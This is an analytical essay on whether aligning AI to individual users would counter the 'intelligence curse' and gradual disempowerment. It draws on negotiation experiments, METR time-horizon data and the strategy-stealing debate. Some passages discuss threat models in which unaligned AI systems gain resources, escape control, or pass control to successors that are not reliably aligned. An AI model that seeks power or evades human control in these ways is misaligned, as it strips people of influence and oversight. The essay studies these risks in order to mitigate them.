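# Why aligning AI to individual users may not break the intelligence curse

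## The intelligence curse and the proposal to align AI to each user

The intelligence curse is the hypothesis that once AI, rather than human labour, produces most of a society's wealth, states and companies will lose their incentive to invest in the people they now depend on. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argued for it in *The Intelligence Curse*. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. One of their remedies is user alignment, which means making an AI system pursue one person's goals and judgment in detail, rather than those of its developer or a general idea of human values. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", replied that personal AI helps slightly but leaves the pressures from companies, states and culture in place. The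 strength of this objection depends on what Drago and Laine wanted user alignment to achieve, which is less than short summaries of their plan tend to suggest.

### From oil revenue to AI revenue

Many states rich in oil or minerals serve their citizens badly, a pattern political economists call the resource curse. The usual explanation is that a government funded by taxes on people's work has selfish reasons to keep them healthy and educated, because sick or illiterate people produce little to tax. It also has some reason to give them a say. When the money comes from oil instead, the government mainly needs oil fields, pipelines, ports and enough soldiers to guard them, so it can neglect nearly everyone else without losing its revenue.

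Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. If data centres and the models running in them produce the wealth, neither a state nor a company gains much by educating a child who will never outperform the machines. The analogy understates the danger in one respect, because oil rulers still need human soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can strike or desert, and sufficiently advanced AI could take over much of that work as well. But the resource curse is only a tendency. Norway was already a settled democracy when it struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, and its citizens kept control of the state. The analogy therefore supports a claim about incentives but doesn't show how long good institutions can resist them.

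Drago and Laine expect AI to replace companies' staff from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. They picture an AI system, released in 2030, that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee for $10,000 a year. Most firms that buy it stop hiring junior staff at first but fire nobody. As later systems handle longer tasks, replacement moves up through management until only the executives remain. At some firms the board then replaces the executives too, a stage that Drago and Laine call their most speculative. For wages, they rely on modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which pay collapses by default as AI takes over more tasks. In another scenario, the share of tasks that only humans can do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover. A lasting share of human-only work could therefore matter a great deal, and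 user alignment is an attempt to secure one.

They mainly fear power concentration, in which a few people keep control and most lose it. But the owners of a firm with no human staff may eventually lose control too. That is closer to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any AI seizing power. A remedy that works against power concentration could still fail to prevent gradual disempowerment.

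### Where user alignment sits in the plan

The plan has three parts, which Drago and Laine call avert, diffuse and democratize. Averting means building defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or using AI to rewrite old, insecure software. They put this first partly because a catastrophe, or the fear of one, would prompt governments to concentrate advanced AI in a few hands, which they regard as the most likely trigger of the curse. Diffusing means getting AI to ordinary people, with a ban on AI systems owning assets as a legal backstop. Democratizing means tying institutions more closely to citizens through measures such as campaign finance reform and public wealth funds.

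Diffusion has a short-term and a long-term half. For as long as people can still add something, developers should build tools that complement them, such as better interfaces, cheap models that run on local machines, and fine-tuning easy enough for a small business to put its own know-how into a model. Eventually few people can compete with AI on the work itself, and the human role shrinks towards delegating, owning and setting values. User alignment belongs to this later period. Step by step, the mechanism runs as follows:

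1. A developer tunes a model to one person's knowledge, taste and judgment, finely enough that it can act for that person in most economic roles.
2. People send such models out to work and trade, so that the economy fills with agents, each with one human behind it.
3. What an agent earns goes to its person.
4. The state taxes that person's income, not the agent's activities.
5. Because the agents draw on their users' judgment, the users remain a source of wealth, and states and companies keep a reason to invest in them.

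A user-aligned model that advises a person and acts for them in markets, negotiations and politics is an AI representative.

The rules about income and tax are not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose a government gave every citizen the deed to an oil well and taxed the royalties. It would formally depend on its citizens' income, but the wells would pump just as well without the citizens, and the government could take the deeds back. By contrast, nobody can take a surgeon's skill and use it without the surgeon. User alignment therefore breaks the curse only if the model continues to depend on something from its user that nobody can get elsewhere. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel relies on the same condition in *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, which makes a separate case for user-specific models. Raffel reasons that such a model would raise a person's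 value because others could get access to it only by working with that person.

Drago and Laine are fairly modest in their claims. They write that human augmentation is no "infinitely durable fix", and defend it as a way to reach a better-informed future with democracy intact. They say only that user alignment might be key. They expect AI tools to widen the gaps between people, because the most talented stand to gain the most, and they think this will make redistribution more important. But they argue that even a small number of economically useful people would keep states and companies investing in human talent. This is a plausible reason to keep investing in schools, since nobody knows in advance which children will turn out to be exceptional, but a much weaker reason to look after the old or the children who turn out to be ordinary.

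Their plan relies on politics as well as technology, and institutions matter more in it as human labour matters less. But they don't think institutions would be stable on their own. A parliament that taxes AI companies to benefit people with no economic power is working against the incentives of everyone who has it, possibly in the same years that it is writing the rules.

### Tacit knowledge and the limits of prompting

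In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that an AI that outperforms people at most work would still need their knowledge. Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among individuals in incomplete and often contradictory bits, and that markets beat central planners because they let people act on the bits they have. Even a clever corporation can miss the demand for a coffee shop that a resident keeps hearing about from neighbours. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down, so little of it reaches the text that developers train models on. Collecting it all for a central AI planner would require surveillance of the whole of society.

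This is a good argument against a single central AI but a weaker defence of human relevance. Hayek's reasoning leaves decisions to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and that need not be a human. Software on the neighbours' phones could pick up the talk about the coffee shop too, and a market of many competing AI systems, with no people in it, might use local knowledge well. Centralisation could also happen even if it is inefficient. Drago and Laine concede in a footnote that many governments rule territories they badly mismanage, and that it is possible to take over the world without being able to run it well.

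The argument does explain why they want to tune the model and not just give it good instructions. They say most alignment work aims at general human values, or in practice more likely at a corporate statement or a political compromise, and relies on the user's instructions for everything personal. But people cannot put into a prompt what they have never put into words, and the model tends to fill the gaps with "a bland average of what's online".

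In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2026) makes a more technical version of the complaint. Developers usually freeze a model's weights, the numbers set by training, before they release it. A frozen model can learn about its user only through its context window, the text it can take in at once, and even a window of millions of words cannot hold a lifetime of reading and email. Examples in the window mostly help the model find a solution it already learned in training, so it cannot learn a taste too far from its training data, however many examples the user supplies. The user's corrections do not last, so the time spent on them is largely wasted. Gwern reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, a far more intelligent model with millions more of Gwern's words available to it, imitates Gwern less well than GPT-3 did in 2020. One writer's judgment of imitations of their own style is weak evidence,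 and Gwern blames much of the decline on the chatbot training that companies add after the initial training, which they could change.

### How long human judgment stays scarce

The plan needs time because Drago and Laine want people to use the years when AI augments their work to acquire wealth, skills and a share in the AI economy, before their labour loses its market value. They thought people had at least a few such years, based partly on evidence from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have quickened since 2024. Using METR's trend, Drago and Laine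 estimated that agents would be able to complete one-month tasks at 80% reliability in almost seven years, and one-year tasks in almost nine. They added that breakthroughs would very likely shorten these times.

Progress did speed up. In November 2026, METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure is for 50% reliability, so it isn't directly comparable with the older estimate. For GPT-5 in 2025, METR found a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and only 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

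The 50% horizon can be roughly converted to an 80% horizon because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar. Dividing 27 hours by 5.5 gives an 80% horizon of about five hours. Drago and Laine seem to have counted a month as all of its roughly 730 hours. Reaching that from five hours would take a little over seven doublings, or about 26 months, which puts a one-month horizon in early 2029. Their own estimate was early 2032. If a month means 167 working hours, the date is mid-2028.

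The argument above assumes that the measured time horizons are accurate, but they are less certain than their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human timings could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. At the present pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of growth, which is too little to support the seven-year figure.

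Drago and Laine expected vague, context-rich work that is hard to grade to resist automation for longer than well-defined software tasks, and the evidence so far supports them. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, and bases its time estimates on the pace of a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who knows the project. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

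Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about twelve and nine minutes. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since the five hours estimated above is about 25 times OpenAI's figure and 33 times Google's. An 80% success rate is also hard to reach when users give agents impossible tasks, an objection Naam addresses, but a large gap remains.

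Taste and context are still scarce, partly because developers find them hard to turn into training data. But a personal model does this by learning from its user's records and corrections. If a company could copy the model, or train its own on the same records, the user would again have only legal ownership.

### Attempts to build it

Drago and Laine founded a company, Workshop Labs, to make such models. Its product, Garden, offered users a model that was trained on their own emails, documents and calendar and kept learning as new data arrived. Workshop Labs promised an AI with the user's taste and voice, and complete privacy. The privacy was essential to the idea because of the risk of copying. Garden's stated use was to point out insights and connections that its user ought to be thinking about. This is advice and does not itself earn the user an income, so Garden left the economic steps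 of the mechanism untested.

In 2026 Workshop Labs moved to Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. Thinking Machines Lab says it wants everyone to be able to make AI work for their own needs and goals. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) described it as a company of roughly 120 people focused on tools that work directly with humans rather than on full automation. The two companies' goals clearly overlap, but customisable AI is a looser goal than user alignment, since a bank can also customise a model to its needs.

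Gwern proposed a later design of the same kind, called guardian angels, in mid-2026 and founded a startup to build them. Each model would emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences. It would update its weights as the user works, and ask the user when it is unsure. The user would act as chief executive or board of a company of AI agents, deciding what is worth doing and letting the agents work out how to do it. Much of the case for guardian angels is about security, since a model built around one person should be harder to turn against that person with a malicious prompt than a chatbot that serves anybody. Gwern says that guardian angels cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment, and presents them as one layer in a society's defences.

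Gwern also argues that one programmer who has to review the work of ten agents will never be as valuable as ten thousand agents that need no review, because the slowest step limits the whole job. By Amdahl's law, if the human part takes up 5% of a job, speeding up the rest can't make the job more than 20 times faster. In Gwern's design, the model learns from each correction and so needs to ask the user less often, which Gwern thinks can bring it to more than 99% autonomy. The user can then keep pace with the competition while making less than 1% of the decisions.

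## The objection that companies and states will have AI representatives too

Gwern's design is meant to let one person keep pace with the competition, but the competition will also have AI. Kulveit objects that companies and states will gain more from AI than individuals will. This objection grew out of a broader argument about why large institutions serve people.

### Why institutions have needed people

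Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and consent to run, so they tend to suffer when they treat people very badly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

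In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, the money will go elsewhere, and firms will make what whoever receives it wants. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, which limits the damage it can do. But an ideology that AI systems can write, spread and act on would no longer need healthy human followers to survive.

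Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument as Drago and Laine about states' need for taxes, soldiers and officials. They add that a government risks a coup if it mistreats the population its army comes from, and that AI could reduce this risk and help the government predict and shut down protests.

Voting might survive these changes. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do no paid work, partly because they vote. But these states still need the labour of retired people's children, and a government that wanted to cancel elections would need human officials to cooperate. Pensions are good evidence that votes can protect people whose labour isn't needed, but weaker evidence that votes would be safe if hardly anyone's labour were needed.

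Kulveit and colleagues argue that an unhealthy system can damage a healthy one just as easily as the healthy one can correct it, so the state may not restrain companies. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to sway both the law and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing its staff can likewise lobby for rules that let it replace more of them, which gives it more money for lobbying. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy things, but they rely on the state for that income while the state no longer depends on them.

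Aligning each AI system to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, does not make states and companies depend on people again. Even if this problem, known as single-single alignment, were completely solved and each AI did what its principal wanted, a ministry would still not need the citizen. Solving it would make things worse in one respect, because human officials sometimes refuse orders for reasons of conscience and a perfectly obedient AI official never would. Kulveit and colleagues list this obedience among the reasons governments will want such systems. User alignment could restore the dependence only if it met Drago and Laine's condition that the model draws on something from its user that nobody can get elsewhere.

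### The division of agency

*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends AI delegates that advocate for people, as one measure among many. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave them a much larger role in his 2025 post *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, arguing that giving everyone a competitive, aligned representative early enough would resolve most of these concerns. Kulveit (2025) replied on 4 June, in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, that representatives would help only at the margin.

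As an illustration, Kulveit supposes that individuals hold about 60% of the agency in the world, companies 20% and states 20%, and that everyone then gets a personal AI. If companies and states don't get AI too, someone has to explain how ordinary people came to have a technology that its own developers and the US government lack. If they do, every citizen may get some minimum level of AI representation, but whoever spends more on computing power will have a much stronger representative.

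Kulveit doesn't do the following calculation, and its multipliers are made up for illustration. Suppose AI triples individuals' agency and multiplies that of institutions by nine. Individuals' agency rises from 60 units to 180, and institutions' from 40 to 360. The individuals' share falls from 60% to 33%, although each person can do three times as much as before. The multipliers affect the shares only through their ratio. If institutions' multiplier is *r* times that of individuals, the individuals' share is 60 / (60 + 40*r*), which drops below half once *r* exceeds 1.5.

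Whether the share matters depends on what people use their agency for. Someone who wants a diagnosis or a well-drafted will gets the full benefit of the tripling. In a lawsuit, an auction for land or an election campaign, the result also depends on how strong the other side is. So people could benefit from their representatives and still lose influence.

The split also leaves open who loses power. One reader, commenting on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, pointed out that rich people can afford more and smarter AIs, so power would shift among individuals as well. Another asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders. Kulveit's example treats companies and states as agents in their own right, so it fits power concentration if owners and officials keep control of their institutions, and gradual disempowerment if they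 don't.

Kulveit has two reasons to expect institutions to gain more. The first is that individuals and companies both think with human brains today. A person who sues a large company faces better lawyers but can sometimes outsmart them, since the company's best idea is often just the best idea one of its employees had. With AI on both sides, a cheap personal model would face the most capable one available, running for as long as the company cares to pay. The second is that companies have to spread their thinking over many people, who lose information and wait for each other's decisions. Kulveit would bet that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you", because AI could remove much of this waste from a company, whereas a single person has little of it to remove.

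Tacit knowledge is hard to capture, which supports this bet to some extent. Employees have to coordinate, so companies have already written down many of their procedures and decisions, while few people have written down their own taste. But companies also depend on a lot of knowledge that nobody has recorded, which may be one reason agents can complete much longer tasks in benchmarks than in real work at OpenAI and Google. So even if Google is easier to upload than a person, uploading it could still take many years.

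The second reason is that a company can coordinate its agents more easily than individuals can coordinate theirs. Even if the company only has more copies of a model, not a better one, those copies all serve one principal, so they can pool information and accept a loss in one negotiation to gain in another. A million personal agents serve a million principals, each of whom would prefer that someone else bear the burden of fighting the company.

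A commenter on Greenblatt's post added an objection about timing. While AI still needs skilful direction, corporate legal teams and government departments will direct it better than an ordinary person with little time to spare. Once it needs no direction, it can also do that person's job, so they lose their bargaining power. This assumes that AI stops needing skilful direction at the same time as it becomes able to replace most workers. An agent that can read a contract or explain how a bill would affect its user might come years before AI that replaces most workers, and people could use it while they still have some leverage.

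### What happens when unequal agents bargain

Kulveit expected the weaker representative to lose but admitted that this wasn't clear. Kulveit's research group had to cut its own experiments to almost nothing because it lacked funding, but other researchers have since run many.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had one of five budgets. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test, played both sides. On 39 deals that every pairing completed, buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on a seller's profit can be much larger. A seller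 who gets $86 instead of $100 for an item that cost $80 loses 70% of the profit. Some of the harm came from mistakes. The weakest models often exceeded their users' budgets, and some buyers' agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without asking for approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were around 12% or 13% of the mean price, which was about $20. The same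 buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant an even deal, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so tougher instructions could not make up for a weaker model. This was a small, friendly market among volunteers from one company. But if the result holds elsewhere, it is a serious problem for the representatives proposal, because customers won't know to replace a bad representative.

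The stronger negotiator isn't always the model that is more capable in general. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. Within this family, the more capable model won in both roles, largely by holding out longer. This pattern didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, also found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini differ substantially as negotiators, though they score about the same on general benchmarks.

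Negotiating style explains part of this. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. The most successful model opened with an extreme offer and then made measured concessions, which won it both the best terms and the most deals. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the worst terms and the fewest deals. This is awkward for user alignment. A company can choose its negotiator's style for profit alone, but an AI that faithfully copies a gentle person may bargain gently. One participant in Project Deal, for example, asked not to come across as a haggler because the other traders were colleagues.

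Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting. These losses accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain, while the model's capability accounted for 8%. In the GPT pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to 67%, depending on which side would lose less by waiting. So giving the same AI to a tenant who needs a home this month and a landlord with a thousand flats would not make them evenly matched. Liang and Xu point out that a user can instruct an agent to act patiently, but the user still bears the losses from any delay.

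### From consumer deals to politics

These experiments support a modest version of Kulveit's premise: a weaker agent usually gets worse terms, at least against a stronger model of the same family. They don't show that the weaker agent loses everything. Its losses were limited because either side could walk away, and someone who overpays by 2% usually still gains from the purchase. That limit doesn't apply to laws, because people can't opt out of them.

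Political losses can also build on each other, since the winners get to change the rules for the next round. A household that overpays by 2% on everything stays about 2% poorer, but a group that loses 2% of its remaining influence every year has about 36% left after fifty years. Experiments on single deals cannot show which case better describes politics.

Having a weak agent may be less of a disadvantage in politics in one way, since every vote counts the same however good the voter's software is. But votes depend on what people believe. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined having GPT-4 as a representative while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of the stronger o4, and expected the representative to end up convinced of whatever the government wanted. None of the bargaining experiments tested anything like this.

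They also gave both sides something to trade. The commenter who raised the timing problem asked what a representative could do for a menial worker whom robots hopelessly outclass. Better negotiation would not help, because the worker has nothing the other side wants.

### Cheap agreements and rival institutions

The representatives proposal has a better reply on coordination. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle the matter themselves. In practice it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments regulate instead or nobody does anything. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal agents could remove most of these costs.

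Krier imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Each resident's agent estimates how much compensation its user would accept, which is much more if the user has a child with asthma. The agents instantly find each other, add up the amounts and give the factory a single price. To stop one resident from holding out for an absurd sum, neighbours can join a bargaining club, whose software turns their private minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who exaggerates their minimum then mainly risks losing the deal.

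This directly answers Kulveit's point about agents that share a principal. The factory already pays managers and lawyers to coordinate, while most of the residents have never met. If coordination becomes nearly free, the residents should gain more than the factory. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, forecasts a dramatic drop in transaction costs, and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes AI as already collapsing them. The chapter adds that much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent that a shopping site supplies for its own platform is unlikely to organise customers against the site.

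Easier communication, however, doesn't make people honest about what they would accept. Bergemann and colleagues cite Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, no voluntary and unsubsidised procedure can guarantee every deal that would benefit both. Smarter negotiators do not change this. The residents' agents would also have to divide the factory's money among 10,000 people with different ideas of a fair share.

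Krier acknowledges that the outcome of bargaining also depends on whom the law favors. If residents have a right to clean air, the factory has to pay them, and if the factory has a right to pollute, they have to pay the factory. The agents would work equally well in both cases, but the residents would end up much poorer in the second. Somebody must also enforce the agreement, and nobody can enforce one against the state. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits will deter governments from breaking their promises. But an audit restrains a government only if voters, courts or officials can act on what it finds. Krier's coalition gets its power from a law that forces the factory to ask for the residents' consent, so Krier's position is close to Kulveit's conclusion that people need a state that works to empower them.

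The other reply is that institutions don't act as one bloc. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that even the groups now in power in Washington have to lobby for support inside and outside their own party, and that some of their current allies were outcasts in many circles only a few years ago. If several such groups have powerful models, some will defend the arrangements that others attack. In the earlier arithmetic, individuals, companies and states have 180 units each after the multiplication, so individuals acting together could form a majority with either of the others. Companies also compete among themselves.

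Still, an ally has to have something to offer. *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people largely because they needed their taxes and military service. Rivals that use AI to fight and trade would compete for chips and electricity instead, which would push each of them to drop slow human oversight. Rivalry therefore protects ordinary people only while at least one rival wants something they have. In a democracy they have votes, and those who own shares or land would still have something to offer after their labour lost its value.

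## The defence that representatives let people keep what they own

Greenblatt defends representatives mostly as a way for people to keep such property and the influence that comes with it, rather than as a way to win negotiations. *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* describes a competitive, aligned representative that invests its user's savings as well as anyone else's AI could. It also warns its user when shareholders are losing control of a company, or voters of a democracy, while the user can still act. If users seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, it tells them, unless they have asked it not to.

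This defence relies on self-interest, so people don't need to be altruistic or well organised. Greenblatt expects shareholders and directors, who want to keep their power, to vote to protect it once they understand what they stand to lose. For example, a shareholder who learns that a new class of shares will make their vote worthless has a selfish reason to oppose it. Greenblatt thinks that even people without a representative could learn about such a threat by asking any AI that wasn't deliberately misleading them, and doubts that very powerful people would fail to ask.

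### Copying whatever works

Greenblatt calls this strategy stealing, which means keeping one's share of wealth or influence by copying whatever works for the most successful actors. The idea comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He imagines that an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, then each group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people keep about 99% of the total. The assumption is that people can copy the AI in this way.

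The same reasoning applies to companies and states. If individuals start with 60% of the agency, as in Kulveit's example, and can copy everything institutions do, they should still have 60% at the end. Kulveit claims that institutions will have better AI, which would mean that individuals can't copy everything institutions do. Greenblatt would narrow this gap by getting AI companies to release models more often, so that the public's models lag less behind the companies' own.

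A household with $20,000 can't build a data centre, but it can buy shares in a company that does, if the law allows it. A commenter on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules therefore help investors who have access to grow their wealth faster than everyone else, though they don't help AI systems grow theirs faster than people.

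Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the economic side of Greenblatt's case in more detail. It accepts that people will stop earning wages. But if AI systems do all the work and earn nothing, all income comes from capital, which people own. If AI systems do earn wages, Davidson expects those wages to fall to roughly the cost of the computing power they run on, because companies can easily make more copies. That would leave the AI systems with nothing to save. If they somehow earned more, people could tax it at over 50%.

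One commenter objected that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but expected them to get close. Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property, because an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervising it and still keep the proceeds.

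### A lasting gap or a single loss

Whether people keep their share depends on whether their wealth grows as fast as everyone else's. Let *s* be individuals' share at the start, and suppose that institutions' holdings grow faster than individuals' by *d* a year. After *t* years, the individuals' share is

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(dt))

These numbers are only illustrative. With *s* at 60% and *d* at 5%, individuals' share drops below half after about eight years and to about 25% after 30. If *d* is 1%, they still have 53% after 30 years, but only 36% after a century. If they instead lose 10% of their holdings once, and both sides then grow at the same rate, they keep about 57% indefinitely.

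In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt and a critic disagreed about what they called the alignment tax, meaning the performance or growth that people give up to keep an AI system aligned and under human control. Greenblatt expects people to make this sacrifice roughly once, while the critic expects them to keep making it.

Greenblatt's example has two AI companies. Company A wants only for its AI systems to gain power, while company B wants its own people to stay in charge. If alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything A's does and defer to people only about how to use the results, so B loses almost nothing. If it isn't solved, B might stop for a month to work on it. Suppose B's lead is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. After the delay, B still finishes first a third of the time. If the month's work has an even chance of succeeding,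 B wins with its people in charge one time in six, compared with one in two if alignment had required no delay.

So a one-time cost can be very large. A single loss of two thirds of individuals' holdings would cut their share from 60% to 33%. A lasting gap of 5% would reduce their share by the same amount in about 22 years, and the share would then keep falling.

The critic thinks people will always be able to gain an advantage by taking more risk. Making sure that an AI is aligned takes a lot of work, even when it is aligned, and competitors can skip the checks. Even a perfectly obedient AI might tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner might agree. If owners accept the same odds for every generation, the chance that all the successors are aligned falls below half by the seventh. Greenblatt answers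 that sufficiently aligned AI systems would work to keep their successors aligned. People would then have to do the extra work of alignment just once, provided that owners give their AIs time to align the successors.

The formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) assumes a lasting capability gap between AIs and people. Each AI's resources grow by the amount it keeps, so an AI that gives some of its output to people grows more slowly than one that gives them nothing. This would be a serious problem for people who depend on AIs sharing output voluntarily, but less of one for people who own the AI, since they can reinvest what it gives them.

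But owners also have to pay their living expenses. Greenblatt notes that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of GDP, and a commenter replied that letting everyone live as comfortably as today would cost more like 100%. If AI makes the economy much larger, today's standard of living will cost a much smaller share of it, so living expenses should add almost nothing to the gap for the rich. Someone with modest savings may run out before then. At an 8% return, a person who spends $40,000 a year needs $500,000 to avoid drawing down their capital.

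### When both sides can lose

Even people with excellent advice could lose ground if others are more willing to risk a disaster. Greenblatt asked whether *Gradual Disempowerment* would still predict that people lose control if everyone had an aligned representative and kept their assets. A co-author confirmed this in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writing that such representatives wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. The paper's team also replied that races may stay hard to avoid because competition happens at so many levels. If coordination is easy, people might be fine, but if it is hard, they might see the danger and still fail to avoid it.

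Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a small game that shows how this can happen. Player A values its own win at 3, player B's win at 2, and a disaster, in which both lose, at 0. B values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B has the same options, except that the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

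B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than a 50% chance. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, despite having every option that B has and moving first. The symmetry argument fails because it assumes that one side's loss is always the other's gain, but here both can lose.

Better advice doesn't help A, since a perfectly aligned representative would recommend surrender. Citizens who care more about avoiding a war than about who governs them could be in the same position against a government that only wants to win. But Dai's game covers a single confrontation and leaves out bargaining. If the players could make binding agreements, A might offer B something not to press the button.

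### People with nothing to invest

Strategy stealing preserves people's existing shares, so it does little for those who own only their labour. One of Greenblatt's critics compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. The first employs one person for $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, while the second spends it all on ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the second. A shareholder with a good representative moves their money there and stays rich. The employee's representative can warn that the job is about to disappear, but the employee has no money to invest.

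Greenblatt doubts that all people will lose power but finds it quite plausible that a smaller group will end up with much more of it. Davidson writes that only "a small fraction" of people will own significant capital by default, and that the trends point strongly towards concentration. This is the outcome the intelligence curse predicts. So Greenblatt and Davidson are mainly answering the claim that everyone loses power, and Drago and Laine can accept most of their defence without changing their minds about the danger to ordinary people.

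In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Laine distinguished the intelligence curse, which concerns the effects of economic, military and political incentives, from gradual disempowerment, which also includes subtler ways culture can go wrong. Laine counts AI-enabled coups as the most sudden form of the curse, but also thinks that everyone could plausibly lose power and that the vast majority are even more likely to lose it.

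Davidson thinks total disempowerment is possible even with aligned AI, but guesses that it is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, which is few enough to make a deal. They would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to avoid losing everything.

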